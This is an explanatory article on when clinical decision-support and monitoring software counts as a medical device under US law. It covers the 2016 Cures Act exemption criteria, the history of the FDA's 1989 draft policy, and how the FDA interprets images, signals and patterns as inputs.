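# When Clinical Machine-Learning Software Counts as a Medical Device: Decision Support and Patient Monitoring

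## When software is a medical device, and what follows

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient, or reference material such as a treatment guideline, to inform a decision about care. US law treats some of it as a medical device and some as ordinary software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of both and sets out how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, interprets the law. One tool uses a patient's cholesterol levels and demographic details from the electronic health record to list cholesterol-lowering drugs for the doctor to consider. It is not a device, provided the doctor can see the basis for the list. Another tool searches patients' medical information for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm. It is a device, so its maker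 has to meet federal rules on safety, evidence and manufacture that do not apply to the drug list.

Whether either tool is a device depends on its purpose, the data it uses, who receives its output, and whether that person can check it. Either could use if-then rules or a machine-learning model without changing its classification, and the FDA has no separate test here for artificial intelligence.

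### The definition and the maker's intent

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code under *Definitions; generally*, defines a device as an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or similar article, or a part or accessory of one, that meets any of three conditions. It appears in one of two official compendia, it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body. To be a device rather than a drug, it must also not achieve its main purpose by chemical action in the body or by being metabolised. The definition doesn't list software, but the FDA has long regulated programs that fit the rest of it.

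Whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on its intended use, because the same code can serve very different purposes. The FDA gives the example of software that analyzes retinal images, which is not a device if it is meant to let staff through a secure door but would be if it were meant to look for eye disease.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from what they say, from the product's design, or from the circumstances in which they distribute it. Advertising and salespeople's remarks both count as evidence. A disclaimer on the label is also evidence, but it cannot settle the intended use of a product whose design and sales pitch indicate a different one.

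When the FDA revised its rule in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), industry commenters wanted the agency to consider only promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The FDA refused on the ground that nothing in the statute required so narrow a scope, according to *FDA Finalizes Long-Awaited Intended Use Rule*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The evidence can include directions to the sales force, internal company documents and even claims that never reached the public, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021).

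Knowledge of how customers use a product can also count as evidence of what its maker intends. But if the FDA has already authorised a device, or the device is exempt from premarket notification, the agency will not treat the maker as intending a new use solely because the maker knows that clinicians have adopted it. As worded, this protection covers only devices, so a company that sells a reference tool as ordinary software, and knows that hospitals run it as a diagnostic alarm, cannot rely on the protection.

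### One product, several functions

Hospital software usually has several functions, meaning distinct things that the program does. A single record system might book appointments, list cholesterol drugs and monitor patients for sepsis. US law classifies each function separately. Under section 520(o)(2) of the Act, the health secretary (in practice the FDA) "shall not regulate" the non-device function of such a product as a device. Combining a sepsis alarm with appointment booking therefore leaves the alarm subject to device law and the booking function outside it.

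When the FDA assesses whether the alarm is safe and effective, it may still consider how the other functions affect it. For example, if the alarm depends on a part of the record system that sometimes drops laboratory results, the FDA can examine that dependence without regulating the record system itself.

### What device status costs and buys

The Act sorts devices into three classes by the controls needed to give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. The U.S. Code defines class I devices as those for which "general controls" are enough: the rules against adulterated and misbranded products, registration with the FDA, record-keeping, manufacturing standards, and the agency's powers to ban or recall. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or testing requirements for that type of product. In September 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software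 That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported that the FDA had put software that flags possible cardiovascular conditions into class II. Class III is for devices for which general and special controls are not known to be enough, and which support life, matter substantially in preventing damage to health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

The class largely decides what the FDA examines before sale. There are three main routes:

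- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the Act. The maker notifies the FDA and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. This is the usual route for class II. Most class I devices, and some in class II, are exempt from it.
- **De Novo classification**, for a new type of device that has no equivalent on the market but whose risks general or special controls can manage. A successful request also creates a device type that later makers can cite in their own 510(k) submissions.
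- **Premarket approval**, the route for class III under the U.S. Code's *Premarket approval*. The application must contain full reports of all the information about safety and effectiveness studies that the applicant knows of or reasonably should know of, in the terms of the U.S. Code. A company cannot send in its favourable trials and leave out the rest.

These routes require very different amounts of evidence. A 510(k) submission compares the product with an older one and need not involve a clinical trial. Calling a sepsis alarm "FDA-cleared" is therefore a weaker claim than calling it "FDA-approved" would be, though both mean that someone outside the company has examined it.

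Makers of machine-learning software like to retrain it, but a significant change to a cleared device can require a new 510(k). Under the U.S. Code, a maker can avoid this by submitting, with the device, a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, changes consistent with it need no new 510(k). The plan may include performance requirements that each change must meet, and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended.

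Other duties govern how a company works. The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* lets the FDA set good manufacturing practice rules. These rules cover design validation before production as well as manufacturing, which matters for software because it isn't made in a factory. After sale, section 519 (records and reports) and section 522 (postmarket surveillance) of the Act apply. Both are listed in the FDA's *FD&C Act Chapter V*, an index of the chapter on drugs and devices. A manufacturer that learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury must report it. The U.S. Code also gives the FDA authority to recall a device when there is a reasonable probability that it would cause serious harm.

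In return, the maker may lawfully sell the alarm as an alarm, make the corresponding claims about it, and gain the protection covering clinicians' unplanned uses. Hospitals and patients get an outside check on the evidence and a way for reports of harm to reach a regulator. None of this exists for the cholesterol list. If a bug made it omit the right drug for a month, device law would not require anyone to tell the FDA.

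### The 2016 exemption

Until 2016 the statute had no special provision for decision support. The FDA relied on a 1989 draft policy until it withdrew that policy in 2005, and then on decisions about particular types of software. Congress added a provision in section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act. The House passed the bill by 392 votes to 26 and the Senate by 94 to 5, and President Obama signed it on 13 December 2016 (Sarata, 2016, *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)*, Congressional Research Service). Software was a small part of a very large law, so the votes are little evidence of what Congress thought about it.

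Section 3060 added section 520(o) to the Act, and with it five kinds of software function that are not devices. Four of them are fairly homely: administrative work such as billing and scheduling; encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, if unrelated to disease; electronic patient records that meet certain conditions; and the transfer, storage or display of test results without interpreting them. The fifth, section 520(o)(1)(E), is the exemption for clinical decision support. In the statute it is a single sentence with one exclusion and three purposes joined by "and". The FDA breaks it into four criteria, which in plain words are these:

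1. The function does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
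4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, the intention being that he or she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

A function must meet all four criteria to fall outside the device definition. One of the FDA's examples, which closely resembles the cholesterol list, is a program that ranks authorised treatments for depression using a patient's diagnosis and demographics and a database of clinical studies. Its user is a professional with time to think, but the program is still a device. It fails Criterion 4 because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, so the professional cannot review the basis for the ranking. Software that advises patients or their carers fails Criterion 3, however clearly it shows the basis for its advice. In the FDA's view, the sepsis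 alarm fails Criteria 3 and 4 because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision too urgent for anyone to check the reasoning first.

Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, a trade press report from the weeks before the signing, explained the five exclusions by the software's low risk to patients. That is a fair account of the motive, but the criteria do not measure risk. A program that makes a trivial suggestion from a skin photograph fails Criterion 1, while one that helps an oncologist choose among chemotherapy drugs can pass all four, even though a bad suggestion about chemotherapy could do much more harm.

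### Where the exemption stops

Two limits make risk relevant again. Section 520(o)(4) preserves the FDA's authority to regulate software that meets the statutory criteria for class III, and the FDA reads this to mean that such software remains a device even if it satisfies all four criteria. The same paragraph preserves its authority over software used in making and transfusing blood products. It is hard to tell from the text how much decision support the class III provision keeps under regulation. Much of it could fit the phrase "substantial importance in preventing impairment of human health" in the class III test. But the test also requires that general and special controls not be known to suffice, and for most advisory software they probably would.

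The other limit is a power to bring functions back under device law. It applies to patient records, to the transfer and display of results, and to decision support, but not to administrative or lifestyle software. The secretary must first find that use of the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The statute lists what to weigh in making that finding:

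- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed to perform as intended;
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgement;
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the output;
- who will use it, and in what setting.

The secretary then has to publish the finding, its reasons and evidence, and a proposed order in the Federal Register, and allow at least 30 days for public comment. The function loses its exemption only if a final order follows. The process is deliberately slow, and it requires evidence that the software is likely to cause harm, even though device law doesn't require the software's makers to report harm.

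### Not a device, not enforced, or actively overseen

Software can be in one of three different legal positions, though people often describe it as just "regulated" or "unregulated". Small changes to a tool for heart disease can move it through all three.

A tool that takes a patient's records and gives the doctor a list of preventive options, with the guideline behind each one, is not a device if it meets all four criteria. The FDA cannot choose to regulate it as one, because Congress has taken the function out of the definition. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law review article, makes the same point about several of the other exclusions, noting that the FDA had already said it did not intend to regulate those categories and that the Cures Act made this mandatory. The article found the questions about decision support less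 settled, since Congress excluded only some of it.

Now suppose the tool predicts the patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA considers a single, specific output like this to fail Criterion 3. But if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, the agency intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The tool is still legally a device, and its maker is relying on a policy that the agency can withdraw.

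If the same tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA does intend to oversee it as a device. Oversight does not always include review before sale, because a device can be exempt from 510(k) premarket notification and still be subject to the quality and reporting rules. A vendor who calls a product "exempt" may mean that it is exempt from premarket notification or that it falls outside the definition of a device, so a hospital would benefit from asking which.

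This sorting relies heavily on the FDA's guidance, which is not law. The guidance on decision support binds neither the FDA nor the public. The word "should" in it means a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. A company also doesn't need to apply for the exemption. It can judge for itself that its product qualifies and sell it, at the risk that the FDA, or eventually a court, disagrees. Most companies still have good reason to follow the guidance closely, because it is the best available forecast of what the FDA will do.

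The FDA can change its guidance quickly. It issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3. That correction was minor, and the agency accepts comments on the guidance at any time. But it can reinterpret a criterion without finding that harm is likely, and a new reading of a word such as "pattern" could change its view of a whole group of products without the secretary proposing an order.

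## The 1989 draft policy and its withdrawal

In a September 1987 draft policy on computer products, the FDA first described which medical software it would exempt from most device requirements. It issued a revised draft in 1989 but finalized neither. Both drafts exempted advisory software if a competent person could check its output before it affected a patient. The agency used this test for more than fifteen years, then withdrew the policy in 2005 without replacing it. Decision support did not have its own general rule again until the 2016 exemption.

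### What the drafts exempted

Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list four kinds of software for which the 1987 draft required no registration, no listing of the product with the FDA and no premarket notification:

- general-purpose articles, such as a spreadsheet that a hospital happens to use;
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice;
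- programs for teaching and non-clinical research;
- programs that gave an opportunity for competent human intervention.

Programs needed premarket notification if they allowed no competent human intervention or were substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Anything that fit none of these descriptions needed premarket approval.

Most decision support depended on the exemption for human intervention. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) preserves the 1989 wording, under which the agency would not actively oversee software "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", for instance where a clinician could check and interpret the output using judgement and experience. The 1989 draft also dealt with blood-bank software and exemption from general controls such as the manufacturing rules.

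The test applied only to stand-alone software of a type the FDA had not yet classified. A component, part or accessory of a classified device took that device's class, no matter who checked its output. In *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* (1997), a trade press report, Ed Larsen, a consultant to the Center for Healthcare Information Management, gave radiotherapy planning software as an example of an accessory. Such a program sets the treatment machine to deliver a calculated dose, so the draft did not exempt it even if a physicist reviewed every plan.

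The draft policy did not change the law. In January 1996 Harvey Rudolph, a senior official in the FDA's device centre, told a workshop on computer-aided diagnosis that a device has to meet every requirement in the statute unless a regulation specifically exempts it. According to the meeting summary from the FDA (1996), he also said that no software policy existed, only a "draft" that had been around for several years. A draft policy is not a regulation, and the software it covered was legally still a device, in much the same position as a product under enforcement discretion today.

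The draft probably lasted so long because the alternatives were unattractive. Rudolph said that applying the full requirements to all medical software would put a "tremendous burden" on the agency and the medical community. To exempt some of it properly, the FDA would have to agree on risk criteria, test them on known products and then write classification regulations. Under the draft, staff could reach a similar result one product at a time. Reviewers of electrocardiogram (ECG) equipment, for example, occasionally decided that a stand-alone analysis package was not an accessory to anything, and exempted it from premarket notification. Watson and colleagues call the draft the agency's operational policy for almost 20 years, though the period from September 1987 to January 2005 is a little over 17 years.

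### The clinician as a safeguard

The argument for the test starts from the fact that advice-only software cannot injure a patient by itself, because somebody has to act on the advice. If that person sees the output before acting, can judge whether it is right, and actually notices mistakes, the software's errors do not reach the patient. FDA review before sale would then add cost but little safety.

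All three conditions must hold, and how well they hold depends on the software. A calculator is the simplest case. An expert system, which applies if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge, is harder. An opaque model, such as a large neural network, is the hardest case because nobody can follow in useful detail how it gets from input to output.

Seeing the output is the easiest condition to meet. A calculator only displays a number, and an expert system that a doctor consults about an infection displays a recommendation. But many programs run in the background and display a warning only when they find something. When they miss a problem, the clinician has no warning to check. For example, the doctor sees an ordinary screen if an expert system lacks the rule for a dangerous drug combination. And if an opaque model ranks the patients on a ward and wrongly puts one near the bottom, nobody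 has a reason to look at that patient's score.

Judging the output separates the three kinds of software more sharply. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, a standard estimate of how fast the kidneys clear waste, is a typical job for a calculator. For a man it is:

(140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in milligrams per decilitre)

A man of 60 who weighs 72 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre has an estimated creatinine clearance of 80 millilitres a minute. A doctor can redo this calculation on paper, and a large error is obvious. For example, if the doctor enters the same creatinine level in micromoles per litre, the unit European laboratories use, the figure is 88 instead of 1.0. The result is then less than 1 millilitre a minute, which would mean the kidneys had almost stopped working.

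A doctor can also inspect an expert system if it displays the rules it applied, and she can ignore a rule she disagrees with. But she can't easily work out how several hundred rules interact, or notice that the developers forgot to write one. An opaque model gives her only an answer to compare with her own opinion of the patient. The answer changes nothing if it matches her opinion, and if it doesn't, she can't tell from the output which of the two is wrong.

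FDA staff had already faced a similar problem with ECG programs. Mark Massi, a reviewer of heart devices, told the January 1996 workshop that the agency worried less about an algorithm's performance if the program used traditional measurements and "an appropriate physician" then reread the trace. Because general clinicians also used the machines, his division still routinely asked for performance statistics for each possible interpretation. He was more uneasy about newer analyses, such as heart rate variability, which could give unreliable data that the user could not verify. Reviewers were therefore considering who the user was and what that person could check some years before the law addressed those questions.

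Noticing mistakes is the weakest of the three conditions, and it can fail even for the calculator. If the doctor types 50 instead of 60 for the patient's age, the answer becomes 90, which looks normal. Only someone who rereads the entries or repeats the sum will catch the error, and people use a calculator so that they don't have to do the sum themselves. Checking an expert system takes more patience, because it means reading the rules behind each recommendation.

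Two 2026 publications describe the working conditions that a useful check requires. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, says that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, have too little time, or face too many automatic recommendations. *Beyond Automation*, a conceptual paper, adds that clinicians need authority, training and a way to escalate disagreements, and warns that without them a process with a human in it may remain "substantively machine-led". Both publications argue for how hospitals ought to organise oversight and do not measure how often clinicians miss errors. But they identify a real gap in the 1989 test, which depended on what a clinician could do with an output and took little account of how busy clinicians act in practice.

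An opaque model may still be more accurate than the rules it replaces. Harry Burke, a physician at New York Medical College, argued at the January workshop that a diagnosis is a prediction, so regulators should assess diagnostic software by its accuracy. That is a good answer to the problem of opacity, but measuring accuracy requires results from many patients, which an FDA reviewer can demand and a doctor treating one patient doesn't have. If the agency waives review because it expects a clinician to check the output, and the clinician can't, nobody outside the company has checked the software.

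### The rethinking of 1996

Rudolph wanted to replace the draft with exemptions based on risk, and he offered the January workshop six criteria that seemed reasonable to him:

- how serious the disease is that the software helps to diagnose or treat;
- the time frame for using the information;
- how well the software agrees with accepted medical practice;
- the format of the data and how the software presents them;
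- whether its recommendations concern an individual patient or patients in aggregate;
- how clear the algorithm is.

Several of these factors would have fixed particular weaknesses in the old test. A doctor with only a minute to act cannot check an output as thoroughly as she could overnight. She can follow a clear algorithm, and she can compare its output with accepted practice. The seriousness of the disease affects how much harm an uncaught error does, but not whether anyone catches it. Rudolph gave the factors no weights, so it is impossible to say how he would have treated a perfectly clear algorithm for a lethal disease.

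He placed computer-aided diagnosis at the high-risk end and said that it needed premarket review. The FDA was already treating some of it that way. In 1995 it had approved the first two computer-assisted devices for evaluating Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, but only to rescreen slides that a person had already examined and judged negative. It classed the devices as diagnostic and had required clinical data from both makers, even though the devices worked alongside human readers.

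In July 1996 the FDA announced a public workshop on software policy and described two problems it had met in applying the test of competent human intervention. Some manufacturers had marketed accessories to classified devices without a submission, most likely because they misunderstood which products the draft covered. The second problem was that the exemption depended on practitioners understanding a program well enough to know when it had made a significant error, and software had become so complex that the agency found it increasingly hard to decide when they did. Clearer drafting could have resolved the confusion over accessories, but not this more fundamental problem.

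The National Library of Medicine co-hosted the workshop, which took place at the National Institutes of Health on 3 and 4 September. The agenda covered definitions, risk categories and what counted as commercial distribution of software. The FDA also proposed to discuss a software quality audit that some makers could undergo in place of premarket notification. The idea was that checking for good engineering practice before production might make a submission unnecessary for many products, which would have moved part of the safeguard from the clinician to the developer.

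Many people in health care thought the FDA was threatening to regulate every computerised record. The report that quoted Larsen opened by warning that the software behind a hospital's patient records and billing "could soon become illegal". Randolph Miller, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University, made the more serious objection in *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software* (1997). To the best of his knowledge, he said, medical software had caused no significant incidents of harm, and computerised systems had prevented many.

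The second half of that claim deserved weight, but the first half was doubtful. *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* recounts that blood banks accidentally released some tainted blood in the 1980s, partly because of software errors. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) recalls the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose defective software caused several fatal overdoses. Miller could fairly reply that the Therac-25 software was part of a machine, but he could not say that about blood-bank software, which is a kind of record system. A lack of known incidents is also weak evidence about products that the regulator was not actively overseeing.

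The blood-bank case was also opponents' best example of the harm regulation could do. Larsen, who was speaking for an organisation that opposed the FDA's plans, said that the agency's response had "basically stopped the industry in its tracks" and that more than half of the companies making such software had since gone out of business. The report contains no figures to support him.

A consortium of informatics specialists, record managers, medical librarians, nurses and physicians responded with *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997), which proposed four categories of clinical risk and four matching classes of monitoring and regulation. Under this proposal, hospitals and other users would oversee most systems locally, and developers would adopt a code of good business practices. The FDA would exempt most clinical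 software and concentrate on systems that posed the highest clinical risk and left limited opportunity for competent human intervention. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which led the consortium, has since said that the proposal also included a decision algorithm for the FDA.

The consortium kept the 1989 test but added a measure of risk. It also pointed out that the FDA's budget limited how many systems it could regulate effectively. Its proposal for local oversight was less convincing. A hospital knows its patients and workflows better than a federal agency does, but a small hospital may have nobody able to test a program, and other hospitals don't automatically learn of an error that one hospital finds.

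In May 1997 Rudolph said that senior staff were considering a draft proposal he had compiled. He wanted a "bright line" between software that was a medical device and software that was not, and he hoped to exempt systems that hospitals built for themselves, though the agency had not decided whether to do so. He thought the FDA might be able to say something within a few months. It never issued the general policy, and the 1989 draft stayed in place for more than seven years after that.

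### One line in the Federal Register

The FDA withdrew the draft policy in its *Annual Comprehensive List of Guidance Documents at the Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a notice of about ninety pages in the Federal Register of 5 January 2005. Page 890 lists "FDA Policy for the Regulation of Computer Products; Draft", dated 13 November 1989, under the heading "Withdrawn Guidances". The agency gave no reason. It seems to have been clearing out old files, since the list contains dozens of other old drafts and the entries around this one cover topics such as review schedules and submissions for diagnostic ultrasound.

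Even the withdrawal date is a little uncertain. The FDA has since said that it withdrew the policy in 2005, but the January list included guidance withdrawn at any time since the previous list in October 2001. On page 867 of the same notice, the agency also mistakenly listed the draft as guidance in current use. A correction to the *Annual Comprehensive List*, published five weeks later on 11 February, removed that entry and confirmed the withdrawal.

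The law firm Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* (2011) calls the withdrawal a "rather unusual step" that left industry "somewhat in the dark", because the agency also removed the draft from its website. Withdrawing an old draft was not unusual, as the length of the list shows, but this one had been the working policy for a whole class of products, and the FDA did not replace it.

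The FDA did not explain the withdrawal until six years later, in *Mobile Medical Applications* (2011). It wrote that the use of software as a medical device had grown exponentially after 1989 and the products had become more varied and complex, so it had concluded that an overarching software policy covering every issue would be "impractical". The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), like its 2019 version, repeats this history almost word for word but gives a different reason for the withdrawal, which is that the draft "did not adequately address all of the issues".

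On the 2011 account, any general policy would have failed, whereas on the later account a better draft might have worked. The later account is easier to defend, since the FDA had by then issued broad guidance on software functions, although it still said that it had no overarching policy. Neither account includes the problem the agency described in 1996, which was that it could no longer tell when clinicians understood the software well enough to catch its errors. The FDA wrote both explanations well after the event, so its 1996 notice is probably better evidence of what was wrong with the test.

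### What changed, and what nobody knew

The withdrawal changed almost nothing in law. The definition of a device stayed the same, and a draft could not exempt a product from the statute. The FDA could still choose not to pursue a product, but companies no longer had a published statement that it would leave their software alone if a competent person could check it.

The rules for accessories continued to apply. The FDA had traditionally treated software that analysed data from a medical device as an accessory to that device, and a program that used data from several devices was usually put in the class of the riskiest one. Some stand-alone products, such as laboratory information systems, had their own classification. A program that worked only from typed-in symptoms and test results had no parent device and often no classification. Its maker could not easily tell whether the agency still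 accepted a clinician's check of the output as a reason not to regulate the program.

The formal classification could be far too strict, because a new type of device falls into class III until the FDA classifies it. Software that only transferred, stored or displayed data from medical devices was in class III until February 2011, when the agency moved it to class I. Until then, a program that copied a blood pressure reading into a record was formally in the same class as a replacement heart valve.

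### From mobile apps to the exemption

The FDA began to rebuild its policy in July 2011 with draft guidance on mobile apps. It proposed to regulate an app only if the app was a device by intended use and either served as an accessory to a regulated device or turned a phone into a regulated device. The draft largely left out decision support, which the FDA took up at a public meeting in September. AMIA (2011) told the meeting that the term "decision support" covered literature searches and patient data reports as well as alerts and diagnostic advice. No single level of regulation could have suited everything in so wide a definition.

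In its final guidance on mobile apps, issued in September 2013, the FDA based its oversight on risk. It would oversee software that met the definition of a device and could endanger a patient if it failed to work as intended, and would exercise enforcement discretion over lower-risk devices. This was closer to what the consortium had asked for in 1997 than anything the agency had published before, but it relied on the FDA's own judgement of risk and gave developers no right to an exemption.

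In 2014, the FDA and two other federal agencies went further in a proposed strategy for health information technology. They divided the field into administrative, health management and medical device functions, and put most clinical decision support under health management. They considered the safety risks of health management functions generally low compared with the benefits, and did not think regulation should be the first response. The FDA did not intend to focus its oversight on software with these functions, even if it met the definition of a device.

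Regulation of software that only moved or displayed device data loosened quickly. In 2011 the FDA moved it from the strictest class of device to class I. In a 2014 draft, the agency said it did not intend to enforce even registration, reporting or quality rules against this software, as the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels reported at the time. The FDA made that policy final in February 2015, and in December 2016 Congress removed most such software from the definition of a device.

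Congress treated decision support more cautiously. Thorogood and colleagues trace the 2016 exemption back to the older exception for software that allowed competent human intervention. Both depend on a professional being able to review the program's output before it affects the patient. The 1989 draft required only that a clinician could check and interpret the output, whereas Criterion 4 also requires access to the basis for the recommendation. Thorogood and colleagues warned in 2018 that inscrutable algorithms were already eroding the exception. A developer who meets all four criteria has a firmer position than any company had under the draft, because the FDA cannot withdraw a statute by adding it to a list. The agency began to interpret the new conditions in drafts from 2017 and 2019.

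Congress also left some software out of the 2016 exemption even though a competent person can check its output. In the 1990s a stand-alone program that interpreted ECGs could, in rare cases, avoid premarket notification, and FDA reviewers were less strict about its accuracy if a suitable physician reread every trace. That second reading makes no difference under the 2016 exemption, because the program analyses an electrical signal from the heart and so fails Criterion 1.

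## Which data a tool reads: medical information, signals and patterns

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by its input data. The FDA interprets them together, with Criterion 1 covering the data that devices use (images, signals and patterns) and Criterion 2 covering the data that non-device decision support uses (medical information).

In the FDA's guidance, a function nearly always meets both Criterion 1 and Criterion 2 or fails both. Of the 32 examples of functions that remain devices, 23 fail both criteria and none fails only one. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the words "image", "signal" and especially "pattern".

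### Images, signals and patterns

Medical images are the easiest type of data to recognise. They include CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI images, and other images taken for a medical purpose, such as photographs of skin or tissue slides. A picture taken for another reason also counts once software analyses it for a medical purpose, such as checking a holiday photo for melanoma.

A signal is a measurement that typically requires a laboratory test instrument or a sensor system. When a laboratory tests blood for potassium, for example, a chemical reaction produces an electrical or optical signal, which software converts into a potassium level. A sensor system (the statute's term is "signal acquisition system") measures something inside, attached to or outside the body for a medical purpose. ECG leads are the standard example of a sensor system. In 2026 the FDA added that these systems may use "continuous,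 near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement".

The FDA interprets "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a sensor system. Its examples are an ECG waveform, the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, and a genetic sequence. The FDA includes the genetic sequence, though nobody measures the patient repeatedly, because a sequencing machine detects light from tagged DNA and software turns the light into a long string of bases. It also counts as patterns files that list where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence.

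Under the 2026 guidance, measurements taken at separate points in time, such as routine vital signs at a clinic visit, "generally do not, by themselves, constitute a pattern". A single blood pressure reading from an office visit is therefore an acceptable input, even though the cuff is a sensor.

The FDA reads the verbs in Criterion 1 ("acquire, process, or analyze") broadly. Software fails the criterion if it assesses the clinical meaning of a signal, pattern or image. It also fails if it measures a nodule on a scan, calculates heart rate from an ECG trace, or converts a laboratory instrument's response into a potassium level. But once the laboratory has reported the potassium level, other software may use it as medical information.

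### What counts as medical information

In 2022 the FDA defined medical information about a patient as the type that "normally is, and generally can be, communicated" in a clinical conversation between professionals, or between a professional and a patient who are making a decision. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says this interpretation "raised eyebrows". Criterion 2 does not mention conversations, and a conversation is an odd standard for software, which is useful partly because it can weigh facts that busy people would never mention to each other.

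The 2026 guidance defines medical information about a patient as information used in the patient's care or related to it. The FDA still expects that professionals could generally discuss this information, but whether they commonly do so is no longer decisive. Rarely discussed information can qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care and if people can understand it properly in context. According to a footnote, such sources reflect knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely accepts and that scientific evidence supports. They include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, consensus documents and textbooks.

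Suppose a program uses a published frailty score that surgeons rarely mention to one another. Under the 2022 wording, its maker would have had to argue that the score belonged in a normal clinical conversation. Now the maker can point to a guideline that recommends it. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a briefing from the law firm AGG, concludes that developers can use a broader set of patient data. That seems right, but it is unclear how much broader. The FDA's list includes peer-reviewed literature, but the footnote also makes wide acceptance a criterion, and a single article can report a finding that most specialists doubt.

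FDA officials gave examples of data that do not meet the criteria at a March town hall for industry, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). One program predicts cardiovascular risk partly from genetic variants with no established relevance to its recommendation. Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director, said that it fails Criteria 1 and 2. Another program drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and adds a diagnosis based on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. It never analyses an image but still fails Criterion 2, a rare case of a function failing that criterion independently of Criterion 1.

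Software that fails Criterion 1 still fails it even if a published study has validated the software. Someone asked about a program, validated in a peer-reviewed clinical study, that analyses the characteristics of a patient's voice in a short recording and makes recommendations about mental illness. Deoras replied that it would probably fail both criteria because a voice recording is a signal or pattern.

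Results from medical devices are generally medical information if the software meets Criterion 1 and uses the results in line with the device's labelling. The FDA's examples include a blood pressure of 120/80 from a lawfully marketed device, a glucose level in the health record, an ECG report on which a clinician has described an abnormal rhythm, and a statement that a lawfully marketed detection program has made twelve marks on an image. Judging by the last example, the FDA does not require a person to have done the interpreting. In all these examples, though, either a health professional or a product subject to device law has already turned the raw measurement into a finding.

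### The paired examples

The FDA uses examples, not a formula, to distinguish a pattern from a series of ordinary results. When an example describes a device, the FDA says readers can assume that the function meets every criterion not listed as failed.

Glucose is the simplest example. A single laboratory result is medical information, and software can combine such results with a diagnosis of pre-diabetes to suggest next steps, such as more frequent visits or a referral. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose throughout the day, are a pattern. In the FDA's example, software checks the monitor's output every 30 minutes for low blood sugar and notifies the clinician. That program fails all four criteria because its output is also specific and urgent, so the example does not show the effect of the data type alone. But the readings themselves meet the definition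 of a pattern, so a program that used them only to suggest topics for an annual check-up would also fail Criterion 1.

The heart rhythm examples show the effect of the input more clearly. A patient wears a Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder, and a cardiologist who reads the recording writes that it shows atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Software can use that written diagnosis to rank treatments. If the software instead analyses five successive intervals between heartbeats from the same recording, the FDA considers those intervals a pattern because of how frequently the measurements are taken. At 75 beats a minute, five intervals last four seconds. The software is still analysing a pattern even if the intervals are already in the patient's medical record, or if it only identifies a possible irregularity and recommends a follow-up test.

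The same distinction applies to a radiologist's report and the scan it describes. Software can use a report of low bone density and tiny fractures, together with the patient's age and sex, to list follow-up options, but it can't look for the fractures on the scan. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over a program that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, but would actively oversee the program if it also took measurements from the image.

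The same distinction applies to genetic test results. Software can meet Criterion 1 if a clinician enters a specific mutation from an FDA-authorised lung cancer test and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. It fails Criterion 1 if it takes the patient's whole file of variants and recommends treatments from it. Both inputs might contain the same mutation, but in the second case the software has to find it among the other variants and determine that it matters.

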